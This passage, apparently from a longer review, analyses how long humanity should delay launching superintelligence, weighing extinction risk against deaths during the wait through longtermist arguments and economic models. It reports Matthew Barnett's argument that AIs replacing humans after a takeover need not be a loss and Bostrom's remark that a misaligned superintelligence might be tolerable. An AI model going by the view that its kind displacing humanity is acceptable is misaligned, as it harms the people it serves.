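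They do not have to be sure of such a safe future, though. Even a 1% chance of it would make the expected future about 100,000 centuries long, so removing one percentage point of risk would be worth 100,000 years.

### The effect of neglected assumptions

In his other paper, Thorstad objects to how longtermists calculate the benefits of safety. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10^16 people might live over the next billion years. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. People today can do something about the risk in this century, but much less about the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

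Another mistake is to ignore all the dangers except the one being reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable model, saving a year of life would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad recalculates this with a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and gets $50 to $200. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

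Longtermists may also greatly overestimate how many people will ever live. They usually estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but people in rich countries have fewer children than they could afford. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In the earlier example, where a ten-year wait loses 600 million lives, this projection makes an immediate launch better if the launch risk is below about 2%, compared with 0.000006% if 10^16 future lives are at stake.

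This projection is a weak guide to a world with superintelligence. People who had stopped ageing would need fewer children to keep the population from shrinking, and minds on computers could multiply by copying themselves. Thorstad acknowledges that such minds might expand much faster than humans would. His calculation is therefore a stronger objection to longtermists who expect future people to be ordinary humans than to those who expect AI to transform the future.

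### Influence that fades

Even if the future is vast, people may be unable to change it predictably. Tarsney (2023) tests this worry in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years. Research to prevent existential catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

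Tarsney deliberately assumes that the research has little effect. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two-trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

Later events can cancel the benefit. Humanity might survive thanks to the research and then die out in another catastrophe. Or, if humanity had died out without the research, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events occur at a yearly rate r, the chance that the research still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 0.1%, this chance is 37% after a thousand years and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand.

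Tarsney assumes that if people survive, they will spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. On these assumptions, the research does more good than the health programmes if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. If people never leave the solar system, r has to be below roughly one in 80 million a year. Thorstad thinks settlement would be slower, because colonists would take perhaps a thousand years to fill one planet before moving to the next. Slower settlement alone lowers the 0.0135% limit by a factor of almost ten.

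Allowing for uncertainty strengthens the case for research. Civilisation might become extremely stable, or each star might support vastly more than 300 million minds, and these possibilities account for most of the expected value. Tarsney therefore finds longtermism robust for anyone willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Anyone else who wants to support longtermism needs to defend claims about the future that are plausible but far from obvious.

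His argument weakens the case for delaying the launch of superintelligence less than it weakens the case for a small grant. A delay that removes one percentage point of risk changes humanity's chance of survival 500 billion times as much as his grant does. Fading influence still affects how valuable that percentage point is.

The table expresses these disagreements in years. It uses the effective length of the future, which is its length after allowing for discounting and the chance that it ends early. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about 1% of that length. The figures count possible people, and assume that the launch risk is small and that nearly all value comes after the launch.

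| Assumption | Effective length of the future | Delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years, with no discounting (Bostrom) | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| A 0.0135% yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit (Tarsney's limit) | 7,400 years | 74 years |
| A 20% risk of extinction in every century (Thorstad's example) | 500 years | 5 years |
| A discount rate of 1% | 100 years | 1 year |
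| A discount rate of 3% | 33 years | 4 months |

McAleese guessed that a year of safety work removes about one percentage point of launch risk. If so, waiting is worthwhile even with a 20% risk of extinction in every century. Under Thorstad's pessimism, safety matters much less than Bostrom claims, but still more than speed. A 3% discount rate makes speed more important than safety, because a year's delay then loses more than the safety work gains.

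### Who would inherit the future?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects on different grounds, arguing that an AI takeover need not destroy the value of the far future. AIs that killed everyone could still settle the galaxy themselves, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave nobody to settle it. If those AIs were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian who counts all happiness equally would have no obvious reason to prefer human descendants. Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to one generation dying and another taking over. He suspects that many supporters of delay rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

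In his 2003 argument, Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AIs. The larger of his estimates of potential future lives consists of simulated people. By his definition, an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently and drastically reduced what Earth-originating intelligent life could achieve.

Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But because AI might let them live much longer, he thinks they have good reason to want faster progress if the risk of extinction is below about 15%. He accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thinks the risk is very high, such as above 50%.

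One reply is that AIs might have no experiences, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness. Barnett answers that many longtermists believe consciousness depends on what a mind computes rather than what it is made of, so they should expect advanced AIs to be conscious. Another reply is that AIs might not care about anything people value. Barnett thinks they could also turn out to care more about others' welfare than humans do. A critic discussing his argument objected that he had no evidence for treating the two futures as comparable and could not shift the burden of proof to people who doubted that they were.

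Barnett's argument would change Bostrom's conclusion only if an AI future were almost exactly as valuable as a human one. If it were 90% as good, a takeover would lose a tenth of the value, and removing one percentage point of takeover risk would justify a delay of a million years instead of ten million. A ten-year delay would be too long for the same reduction in risk only if the AI future were at least 99.9999% as good.

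There is a strong reason to find out before launching whether an AI future would be better or worse than a human one, even if, as Barnett could argue, both are equally likely and the average difference is zero. If an AI future might be 50% worse or 50% better, spending a few decades on research into AI minds would sacrifice almost nothing on Bostrom's scale and might prevent an immense loss. The research would be useless only if it could not distinguish the two cases or if nobody would act on the answer.

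There is also some reason to prefer a future controlled by humans. People know that they are conscious, and most of them care about their own happiness and their children's. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence that had taken over would be conscious or care about happiness. This is weak evidence about what humans would do with a galaxy, but it makes treating the two futures as equally good hard to defend.

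### What each side has to deny

The longtermist case for delay rests on four premises. Anyone who accepts all four should be willing to wait even if hundreds of millions of people die in the meantime, so someone who wants to launch soon has to reject at least one.

| Premise to reject | Possible reason | What then decides the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible people count | Narveson's neutrality | Whether launching or waiting is better for people who exist |
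| The future is long, and later lives count about as much as earlier ones | A high discount rate, or near-certainty that humanity will die out soon anyway | How much risk each year of waiting removes |
| An AI catastrophe would destroy much of the future's value | Barnett's argument about AI successors | Whether launching or waiting is better for people who exist |
| Waiting lowers total existential risk | Slow progress on safety, or growing danger from other technologies | Which launch date carries the least total risk |

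Only the last of these rejections is consistent with longtermism. Someone can care above all about the far future and still want superintelligence soon because they think waiting is more dangerous, which is a factual disagreement with other longtermists.

A longtermist can favour delay and still think that deaths during the wait are terrible, as long as they also think those deaths do not outweigh the future that safety work would protect. This is easy to defend with Bostrom's numbers for the future population. If there will be only 30 billion future people, it depends on how much risk the wait removes.

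Short-termists who favour delay can reject the claim that superintelligence would save many people alive today, on the grounds that the cures are too speculative or too far off. Or they can accept it and argue that safety work would save even more of those people. If a year's delay means 60 million preventable deaths in a world of 8.3 billion, and every life counts equally, the second argument requires that year to lower the risk of the launch killing everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points.

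## How much extinction risk would be worth it for people alive today?

Anyone who sets possible future people aside still has to decide whether superintelligence would be good for people alive today. In the simplest version, humanity launches it now or never. The cut-off is the highest extinction risk at which launching is still better than never launching. Published cut-offs range from far below 1% to 100%, depending mainly on how much wealth or extra life a successful launch would bring and how much people would value those gains compared with the life they already have.

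### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery instead, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. Without the operation, his patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but rising risk of dying each day. The operation may kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether to have it depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much they value distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

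As in the surgery analogy, refusing is not safe. But the average person has about 40 years left, not several months, and so is more like a healthy 33-year-old who will die of heart disease at 73. That person may want the operation one day but has far more to lose by having it now. Surgery also differs in that a surgeon can say how many earlier patients died, and a failed operation kills only the person who agreed to it.

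Bostrom turns the choice into a formula. With a constant mortality hazard m, the expected 1/m years of remaining life are worth q/m quality-adjusted life-years if each year has quality q. Let 0 stand for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. Never launching gives the average person q₀/m₀. Launching gives nothing with probability p, the launch risk, and q₁/m₁ otherwise, so it is better when

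(1 − p) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which is the same as

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If quality of life stays the same and remaining life rises from 40 years to 1,400, the cut-off is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If remaining life rises only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proves untreatable, the cut-off is 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise the second cut-off from 33% to 67%, but the first only from 97% to 99%.

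These are averages. Even with a 95% chance that everyone dies at launch, average remaining life rises from 40 years to 70. The averages also leave out differences between people. If success adds 20 years to each life, someone with eight years left gains on average at any risk below 71%, while someone with 55 years left gains only if the risk is below 27%.

Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any policy. It leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also told a critic that the formula shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Another critic expected people to quote the calculation to argue for speed anyway. The paper's wording makes that more likely, because he states there, with little qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

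Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, plausibly even 100%. That holds only if the survivors would live long and well enough under the superintelligence, and nobody has much idea whether they would.

### What produces the 97%

The 97% assumes that a launch either kills everyone or stops ageing. Simple calculations that are not in the paper show that the cut-off can stay high even if a launch will probably do neither, as long as stopping ageing would add enough years of life. Suppose that a launch that kills nobody has only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise leaves them with their 40. Their expected remaining life is then 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or 53.6 years, and the cut-off falls from 97% to 25%. If the risk of killing everyone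 is 5%, launching is justified as long as a launch that kills nobody has at least about a one in 650 chance of stopping ageing.

But a small chance of a much longer life can also count in favour of not launching. If ordinary medical research also has a 1% chance of stopping ageing in time for people alive today, never launching also gives them an expected 53.6 more years of life, and the cut-off falls from 25% to zero. Even if superintelligence were certain to stop ageing, a 50% chance that other research would do so in time would lower the cut-off from 97% to 49%. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough, though he does say that the possibility could justify a long delay.

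Discounting also matters. With a 3% discount rate and Bostrom's constant hazards, remaining life is worth about 18 present years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the cut-off is 44%. (The 18 is lower than the 23 present years for a life of exactly 40 more years. Under a constant hazard some people die early and others late, and discounting shrinks the late years most.)

### Would you bet your life to double it?

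Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to die now or live twice as long, though the average outcome is the same as not playing. Bostrom takes this as a sign that people are risk-averse about length of life. A standard way to model it is power utility, in which x more years are worth x^(1−γ). A higher γ means extra years add less. At γ = 0, 80 years are worth twice as much as 40, and at γ = 0.5 they are worth about 1.4 times as much.

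Without discounting, the cut-off becomes

1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

Bostrom takes estimates of between 0.15 and 0.35 for γ, which measures risk aversion, from health economics and uses 0.26 as a typical value. At 0.26, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is about 93%, hardly lower than with no risk aversion, while at 0.9 it is about 30%.

Hardly anyone knows their own γ, but people can ask themselves what risk of instant death they would accept to double their remaining years. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about 5.1 doublings. Under power utility, someone who would accept a 10% risk for one doubling would accept the same risk for each further doubling, which compounds to a total risk of about 42%. The table, which is not from the paper, shows the total risk for other answers.

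| Risk of death accepted to double one's remaining years | Implied γ | Cut-off for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 42% |
| 5% | 0.93 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5% |

Someone with the typical value of γ would take a 40% risk of dying today to double their remaining years. Many people, especially the young, would surely refuse. The health economists presumably asked about ordinary lengths of life, and answers about ten extra years in old age may be a poor guide to how people would view an even larger gamble with the whole rest of their lives.

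If γ is 1 or more and only the years ahead count, no risk of instant death is acceptable for any number of extra years, because having zero years left is infinitely bad. Taken literally, this rules out even crossing a road to live longer. The result changes if people count their whole life from birth. A 33-year-old who would otherwise die at 73 would then accept up to a 79% risk of dying immediately for a chance to live to 1,433 if γ = 1, and up to a 44% risk if γ = 2. Anyone who quotes a value for γ therefore also has to say whether they are counting years from birth or from now.

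Bostrom's more elaborate models, most of which concern how long to wait, assume a γ of 0.26, a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch. With those assumptions, the now-or-never cut-off is about 61%, which is well below 97% but still higher than most experts' estimates of the risk.

### Paying for growth with extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts with gains in income rather than lifespan. In his example, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. People can stop using AI at any time and keep the income they have reached.

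One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% from then on, but brings a 1% chance of losing every later year of life. To compare the two, Jones needs to know how much consumption a year of life is worth. A typical American figure is $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so he values a year of life at six years' consumption. A 1% chance of losing it therefore costs as much as 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained, so people should carry on. In general, they should do so as long as

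yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

As people get richer, they would give up more years' consumption for a year of life. They should stop using the technology when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% extinction risk then equals the 10% gain in consumption.

How soon this happens depends on γ, which Jones applies to consumption instead of years of life. With γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises by one year's consumption each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. To rise from six years' consumption to ten, consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33%, so someone with log utility would accept that risk to become 55 times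 richer.

With γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, no matter how much income rises. A year of life becomes worth ten years' consumption once people are 57% richer. They should stop after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

Even for someone with log utility, the one-in-three result no longer holds if the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%. The first year's risk is then as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while consumption grows by only 10%, so people should never start. Jones points out that the answer also depends on how rich people are. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse, but by the same formula someone who consumes half as much should continue for over five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

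### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk at launch and assumes that AI can reduce mortality. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also halve, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives his cut-offs.

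| γ for consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people in rich countries are already close to the ceiling on wellbeing. That ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units, since both change how long people can expect to live. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer as his table. With a 1% discount rate and a 1% death rate, the value of future years shrinks by 2% a year. Halving the death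 rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, so people would break even at a 25% risk of extinction.

The table assumes much smaller gains in lifespan than Bostrom does. If his 40 and 1,400 years are used in Jones's formula, with 10% growth and γ = 2, the cut-off rises from 29% to about 72%. Removing the 1% discount rate as well raises it to 97%. Neither Bostrom nor Jones does this calculation. They therefore disagree much less about the value of life than the cut-offs of 4.9% and 97% suggest, because the gap comes almost entirely from their assumptions about medicine and discounting.

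Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, but the cut-offs in the table would be the same for existing people alone with a 1% discount rate. Oddly, his model can justify a very large extinction risk even when it gives the future more weight. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and very little discounting, the cut-off is only 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but 91% if AI halves it, because all later generations would live longer too. Bostrom's 2003 argument reached the opposite conclusion. He compared an early launch with a later one, whereas someone who refuses in Jones's model gives up the longer lives forever.

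### A cut-off of a quarter of one per cent

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a far lower cut-off. In its model, AI that takes over the economy raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may kill everyone immediately. With a 3% discount rate and a γ for consumption of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the highest acceptable extinction risk at launch is 0.28%. With log utility, it is 45%. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would probably refuse to develop such AI unless it was almost perfectly safe.

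The 0.28% cut-off depends heavily on how much better life is assumed to be than death. Growiec and Prettner treat being dead as no worse than living on the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, the minimum would be 85 cents. That ratio makes a year of life worth around 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and keeping everything else the same raises the cut-off to about 16%.

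Six is the better-grounded number because economists estimate it from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. It could be too low for large risks, since someone who would take $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a one-in-two chance. But the true number would have to be about 70 times as large to restore the original result.

Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculations and acknowledge that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive. Their paper is more persuasive about spending on safety. Someone with log utility, who would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative was to give up the technology, would also pay 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk. At 30% growth, they would be back to today's consumption in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds.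 Even people willing to take a large risk therefore have good reason to spend money on reducing it.

### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A critic used this to change the deal from a 97% chance that everyone dies to one in which 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. If a lottery picks the survivors, each person's life expectancy is the same in both deals, so the formula gives the same result for both, even though almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous.

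The critic then argued that the first deal is worse because it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the 3% who survive the second could have children and carry on much of what people value. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the second deal, and if the second is monstrous, they should reject both.

Bostrom replied that the simple formula ignores how benefits are distributed and the declining value of extra years, which is why the paper goes on to other models. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology progress, even if the outcomes were equally good by some measure. Some egalitarians would also object to a lottery because it leaves people with very unequal lives, even though it gives them equal chances.

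His first point answers the 97% figure but not the objection. The critic replied that the same comparison works at whatever risk the later models allow. At 20%, for example, the second deal kills 1.7 billion people so that the rest can live much longer, and most people would still call that mass murder. The point about inequality gives some reason to prefer the shared gamble, though it seems odd to prefer a chance that everyone dies just because they would die together. The distinction between killing people and letting technology progress is less helpful, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone is also acting, rather than just letting something happen.

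People accept some policies that are certain to kill a few at random, such as vaccination programmes with very rare fatal side effects. But the deaths are few, the programme protects most of the people it puts at risk, and they or their parents can usually refuse. The surgery analogy leaves out this ability to refuse, and the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a launch would need the consent of the people it endangers. The formula can show that a gamble is good for the average person, but not that anyone has the right to take it for them.

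Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own model, where a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that allowing for this could lower the cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this feeling evolved because a person who takes a risk and dies may leave children or other relatives behind, while extinction leaves nobody.

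### What people want besides longer lives

Another objection is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they can understand. One critic said the paper's patient has no say, because a planner who counts only quality-adjusted life-years decides when to operate. Another thought that ignoring these wishes made the paper's version of the person-affecting view a poor basis for any public decision.

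Concern for relatives might lead an old person to prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person to prefer an earlier one for a grandparent's. Bostrom guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. On concern for humanity as a whole, he replied to critics that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. Others pointed to falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about the living. But people can have few children and still be horrified at the thought of human extinction. Governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would make little sense if nobody cared about later generations.

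The formula can include this concern. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years, and humanity will survive if nobody launches. If a launch fails, they then lose the equivalent of 80 years instead of 40. Their cut-off falls only from 97% to 94% if success brings 1,400 years, but from 33% to 20% if it brings 60. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much as their own 40 years, the cut-offs are 76% and 4%.

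Some critics worry more about outcomes worse than death. Whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and medicine that extends life could make terrible lives last for centuries. Bostrom's formula leaves out this possibility because it gives life after a successful launch a positive quality. If a terrible year is as bad as a good year is good, and both kinds of life would last 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk of a terrible life counts as much as two points of extinction risk. A 10% chance of a terrible life would therefore lower the cut-off for extinction risk from 97% to 77%, and it would be lower still for people who think extreme suffering is much worse than happiness is good.

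## How long is it worth waiting for more safety?

Delaying the launch of superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best launch date depends on how quickly the risk falls and how much is lost in each year of waiting. Models with the same starting risk and the same speed of safety work can still give waits of eight months or 29 years, because they measure that yearly loss differently.

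### The basic trade-off

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers only whether humanity survives and ignores individual deaths. As in the earlier comparison of removable and offset risk, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the year's risk of some other existential catastrophe.

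Suppose the other dangers add up to a 0.1% risk each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. If the launch risk is 20%, a year's work raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. That is 25 times the risk from waiting that year. The gain shrinks as the launch risk falls, and matches the risk from waiting after 29 years, when the launch risk is about 0.9%.

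A government that cares mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it does best to launch when the launch risk falls to about 9%. A newly published safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 6% might therefore lead it to launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people alive today, so the cost of waiting includes every ordinary death. Before launch, everyone faces a mortality hazard m₀ of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the hazard falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The launch risk starts at p₀ and after t years has fallen to

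p₀ × e^(−rt)

where r is the speed of safety work. If the work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105.

Suppose the launch risk now stands at p, and consider one more year's wait. The average person gains the year itself, plus r × p × 1,400 years from the safer launch. Against that, they have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost them (1 − p) × 1,400 years. Setting the gains equal to the loss gives the risk at which launching becomes best:

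p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, p*, the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting, is 18.6%. A launch risk of 20% falls to that level in about 8 months, and a risk of 50% takes about 9.4 years. With 1% progress a year, p* is 69%, so under these assumptions someone facing a 50% risk should launch at once. A year's work would remove only half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5% of people would die waiting, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch.

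The table shows how the speed of safety work affects the wait when the risk starts at 50%.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% (already below it) | None |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest worthwhile wait, about 9.6 years, comes when progress is 7–8% a year. The wait is shorter if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, or very fast, because the work is soon done. With no progress at all, the formula gives the same 97% cut-off as the now-or-never model.

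The exact dates matter less than they seem to. In the 20% case, launching immediately gives the average person an expected 1,120 more years, and waiting the optimal 8 months adds less than one year. Waiting five years reduces the total by only about 2%. A commenter on Bostrom's forum version, who rebuilt the model, found that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years. The same commenter found that the published table wrongly lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, when it should be 31.4 years.

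### Does one person in forty die each year?

Most people face decades of low risk of death followed by a steep rise, and only 0.76% of people died in 2024. The 2.5% hazard would be the right yearly death rate if a child and an 85-year-old were equally likely to die this year. At that rate, about 560,000 people would have died each day, instead of the 170,000 that Bostrom himself gives.

Average remaining life is the right measure when the choice is between deploying the technology now and never deploying it. A delay of a few years should be judged by how many people die during it, and the 2.5% hazard more than triples that number.

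The corrected waits below are simple calculations that neither Bostrom nor his critics appear to have published. The critics have mostly attacked his ethics. The calculations keep the rest of his basic model and leave out discounting. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 0.76% lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 18.6% to 6.1%. A 20% risk takes about 11 years to fall that far. But the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The UN projections suggest it will be roughly 0.9% in ten years, excluding deaths of children born in the meantime. Allowing for this shortens the wait to just under ten years.

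| Launch risk today and yearly progress | Wait at a 2.5% death rate | Wait at 0.76% | Wait if the rate rises from 0.76% as people age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% progress | None | None | None |
| 20%, 10% progress | 8 months | 11 years | Just under 10 years |
| 50%, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 20 years | About 17 years |
| 50%, 1% progress | None | 25 years | About 11 years |

The correction makes no difference to someone who thinks the risk is already 5%, but it adds years to the wait for anyone who thinks the risk is 20% or more. The last row, with slow safety work and a 50% chance of extinction, changes the most. Launching at once is best there only because the model overestimates how many people would die during a delay.

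Adding the danger of wars and pandemics to ordinary mortality would justify 2.5% only if wars and pandemics killed an average of about 140 million people a year, more than twice as many as die of all causes now.

Using a single death rate also obscures differences between people of different ages. With safety progress of 10% a year, someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying, typical of people in their mid-eighties, does best with a launch when the risk is 48%. Someone with a 0.4% chance, typical of a healthy person of about 50, does best to wait until the risk is about 3%. Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

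### The break-even point in lives

By the earlier estimate, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 0.7 percentage points. That rises to about 0.76 points if a safe launch would prevent all deaths. The threshold is slightly lower when the launch risk is high, about 0.6 points at a 20% risk, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

The threshold also falls if the technology would save fewer people. The earlier estimates of expected deaths from a year's delay ranged from 1.3 million to 46 million. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.55 percentage points on the high estimate, but only 0.016 on the low one. McAleese guesses that a year of safety work reduces it by about one point, which is above both thresholds, though not far above the higher one.

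### Impatience and better lives

Bostrom adds the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the γ of 0.26 to his basic model one at a time, keeping each as he adds the next. The table shows the waits he gets after each addition. He uses the 2.5% death rate for all of them.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
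| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. Better lives after launch shorten the wait because each year of delay is another year of the worse life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. But even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching immediately however high the risk. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, people should still wait if the risk is above 34%.

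Using the real death rate matters less under these assumptions. With discounting and doubled quality but no risk aversion, it lengthens the wait from zero to a little over two years at a 20% risk, and from 6.7 years to between 10 and 11 at a 50% risk. Much of the reason not to wait is now impatience for a better life, which doesn't depend on how many people die each year. The quality of life after launch is therefore a better argument for a short wait at a 20% risk than the number of deaths before it.

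With all three complications and 10% progress, people launch when the risk falls to about 21%, whether it started at 50% or 99%. They wait longer if it started at 99%. A 21% risk means more than 1.7 billion expected deaths, and people accept it even in this patient version of the model.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

Safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant speed. Bostrom distinguishes the period before AGI exists from the period between its creation and its wide deployment. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how AGI will be designed. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, increase its abilities slowly and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

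In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. Safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. A launch risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 8% over the following five.

With discounting, better lives and risk aversion included, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends when the assumed rate of safety progress drops. The results show that a pause should end when progress slows, but they don't show when that would happen.

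At the real death rate, a short pause is worthwhile here too, if the burst is as large as he assumes. After 1.3 years, another year of waiting would need to remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk to save lives on balance. At 5% progress, it would remove about 0.5 points. At 10%, it would remove a full point, and waiting would be worthwhile for most of the next five years.

When people can also choose how soon AGI arrives, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build it quickly and then pause before launching it. He considers a case in which AGI would normally take ten years, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year. The best plan in that case is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

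This plan launches at a risk of about 10.5%. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for 3.6 months would lower that to about 8.3%. The slower plan removes about two percentage points of risk, but around 7% of people alive today would die in the extra nine years, so rushing to AGI looks better even at the real death rate.

Rushing to AGI and then pausing looks better only because the model includes the same burst of safety progress whether or not researchers have had ten years to prepare. They might need those years to develop the tests and tools that make the burst possible. If rushing meant no burst at all, the launch risk would stay near 20%, almost 12 points higher than on the slower plan, and rushing would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The plan also depends on someone being able to stop at the last moment. A company that has raced to AGI, with rivals a few months behind,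 may find it very hard to sustain a pause of more than a year.

### If the death rate changes

Bostrom thinks that if mortality changed suddenly around the arrival of AGI, it would more likely rise than fall. AI just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or cause a war, whereas new medicines would still need trials and years of distribution. If the death rate doubled in the scenario where AGI is available now, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

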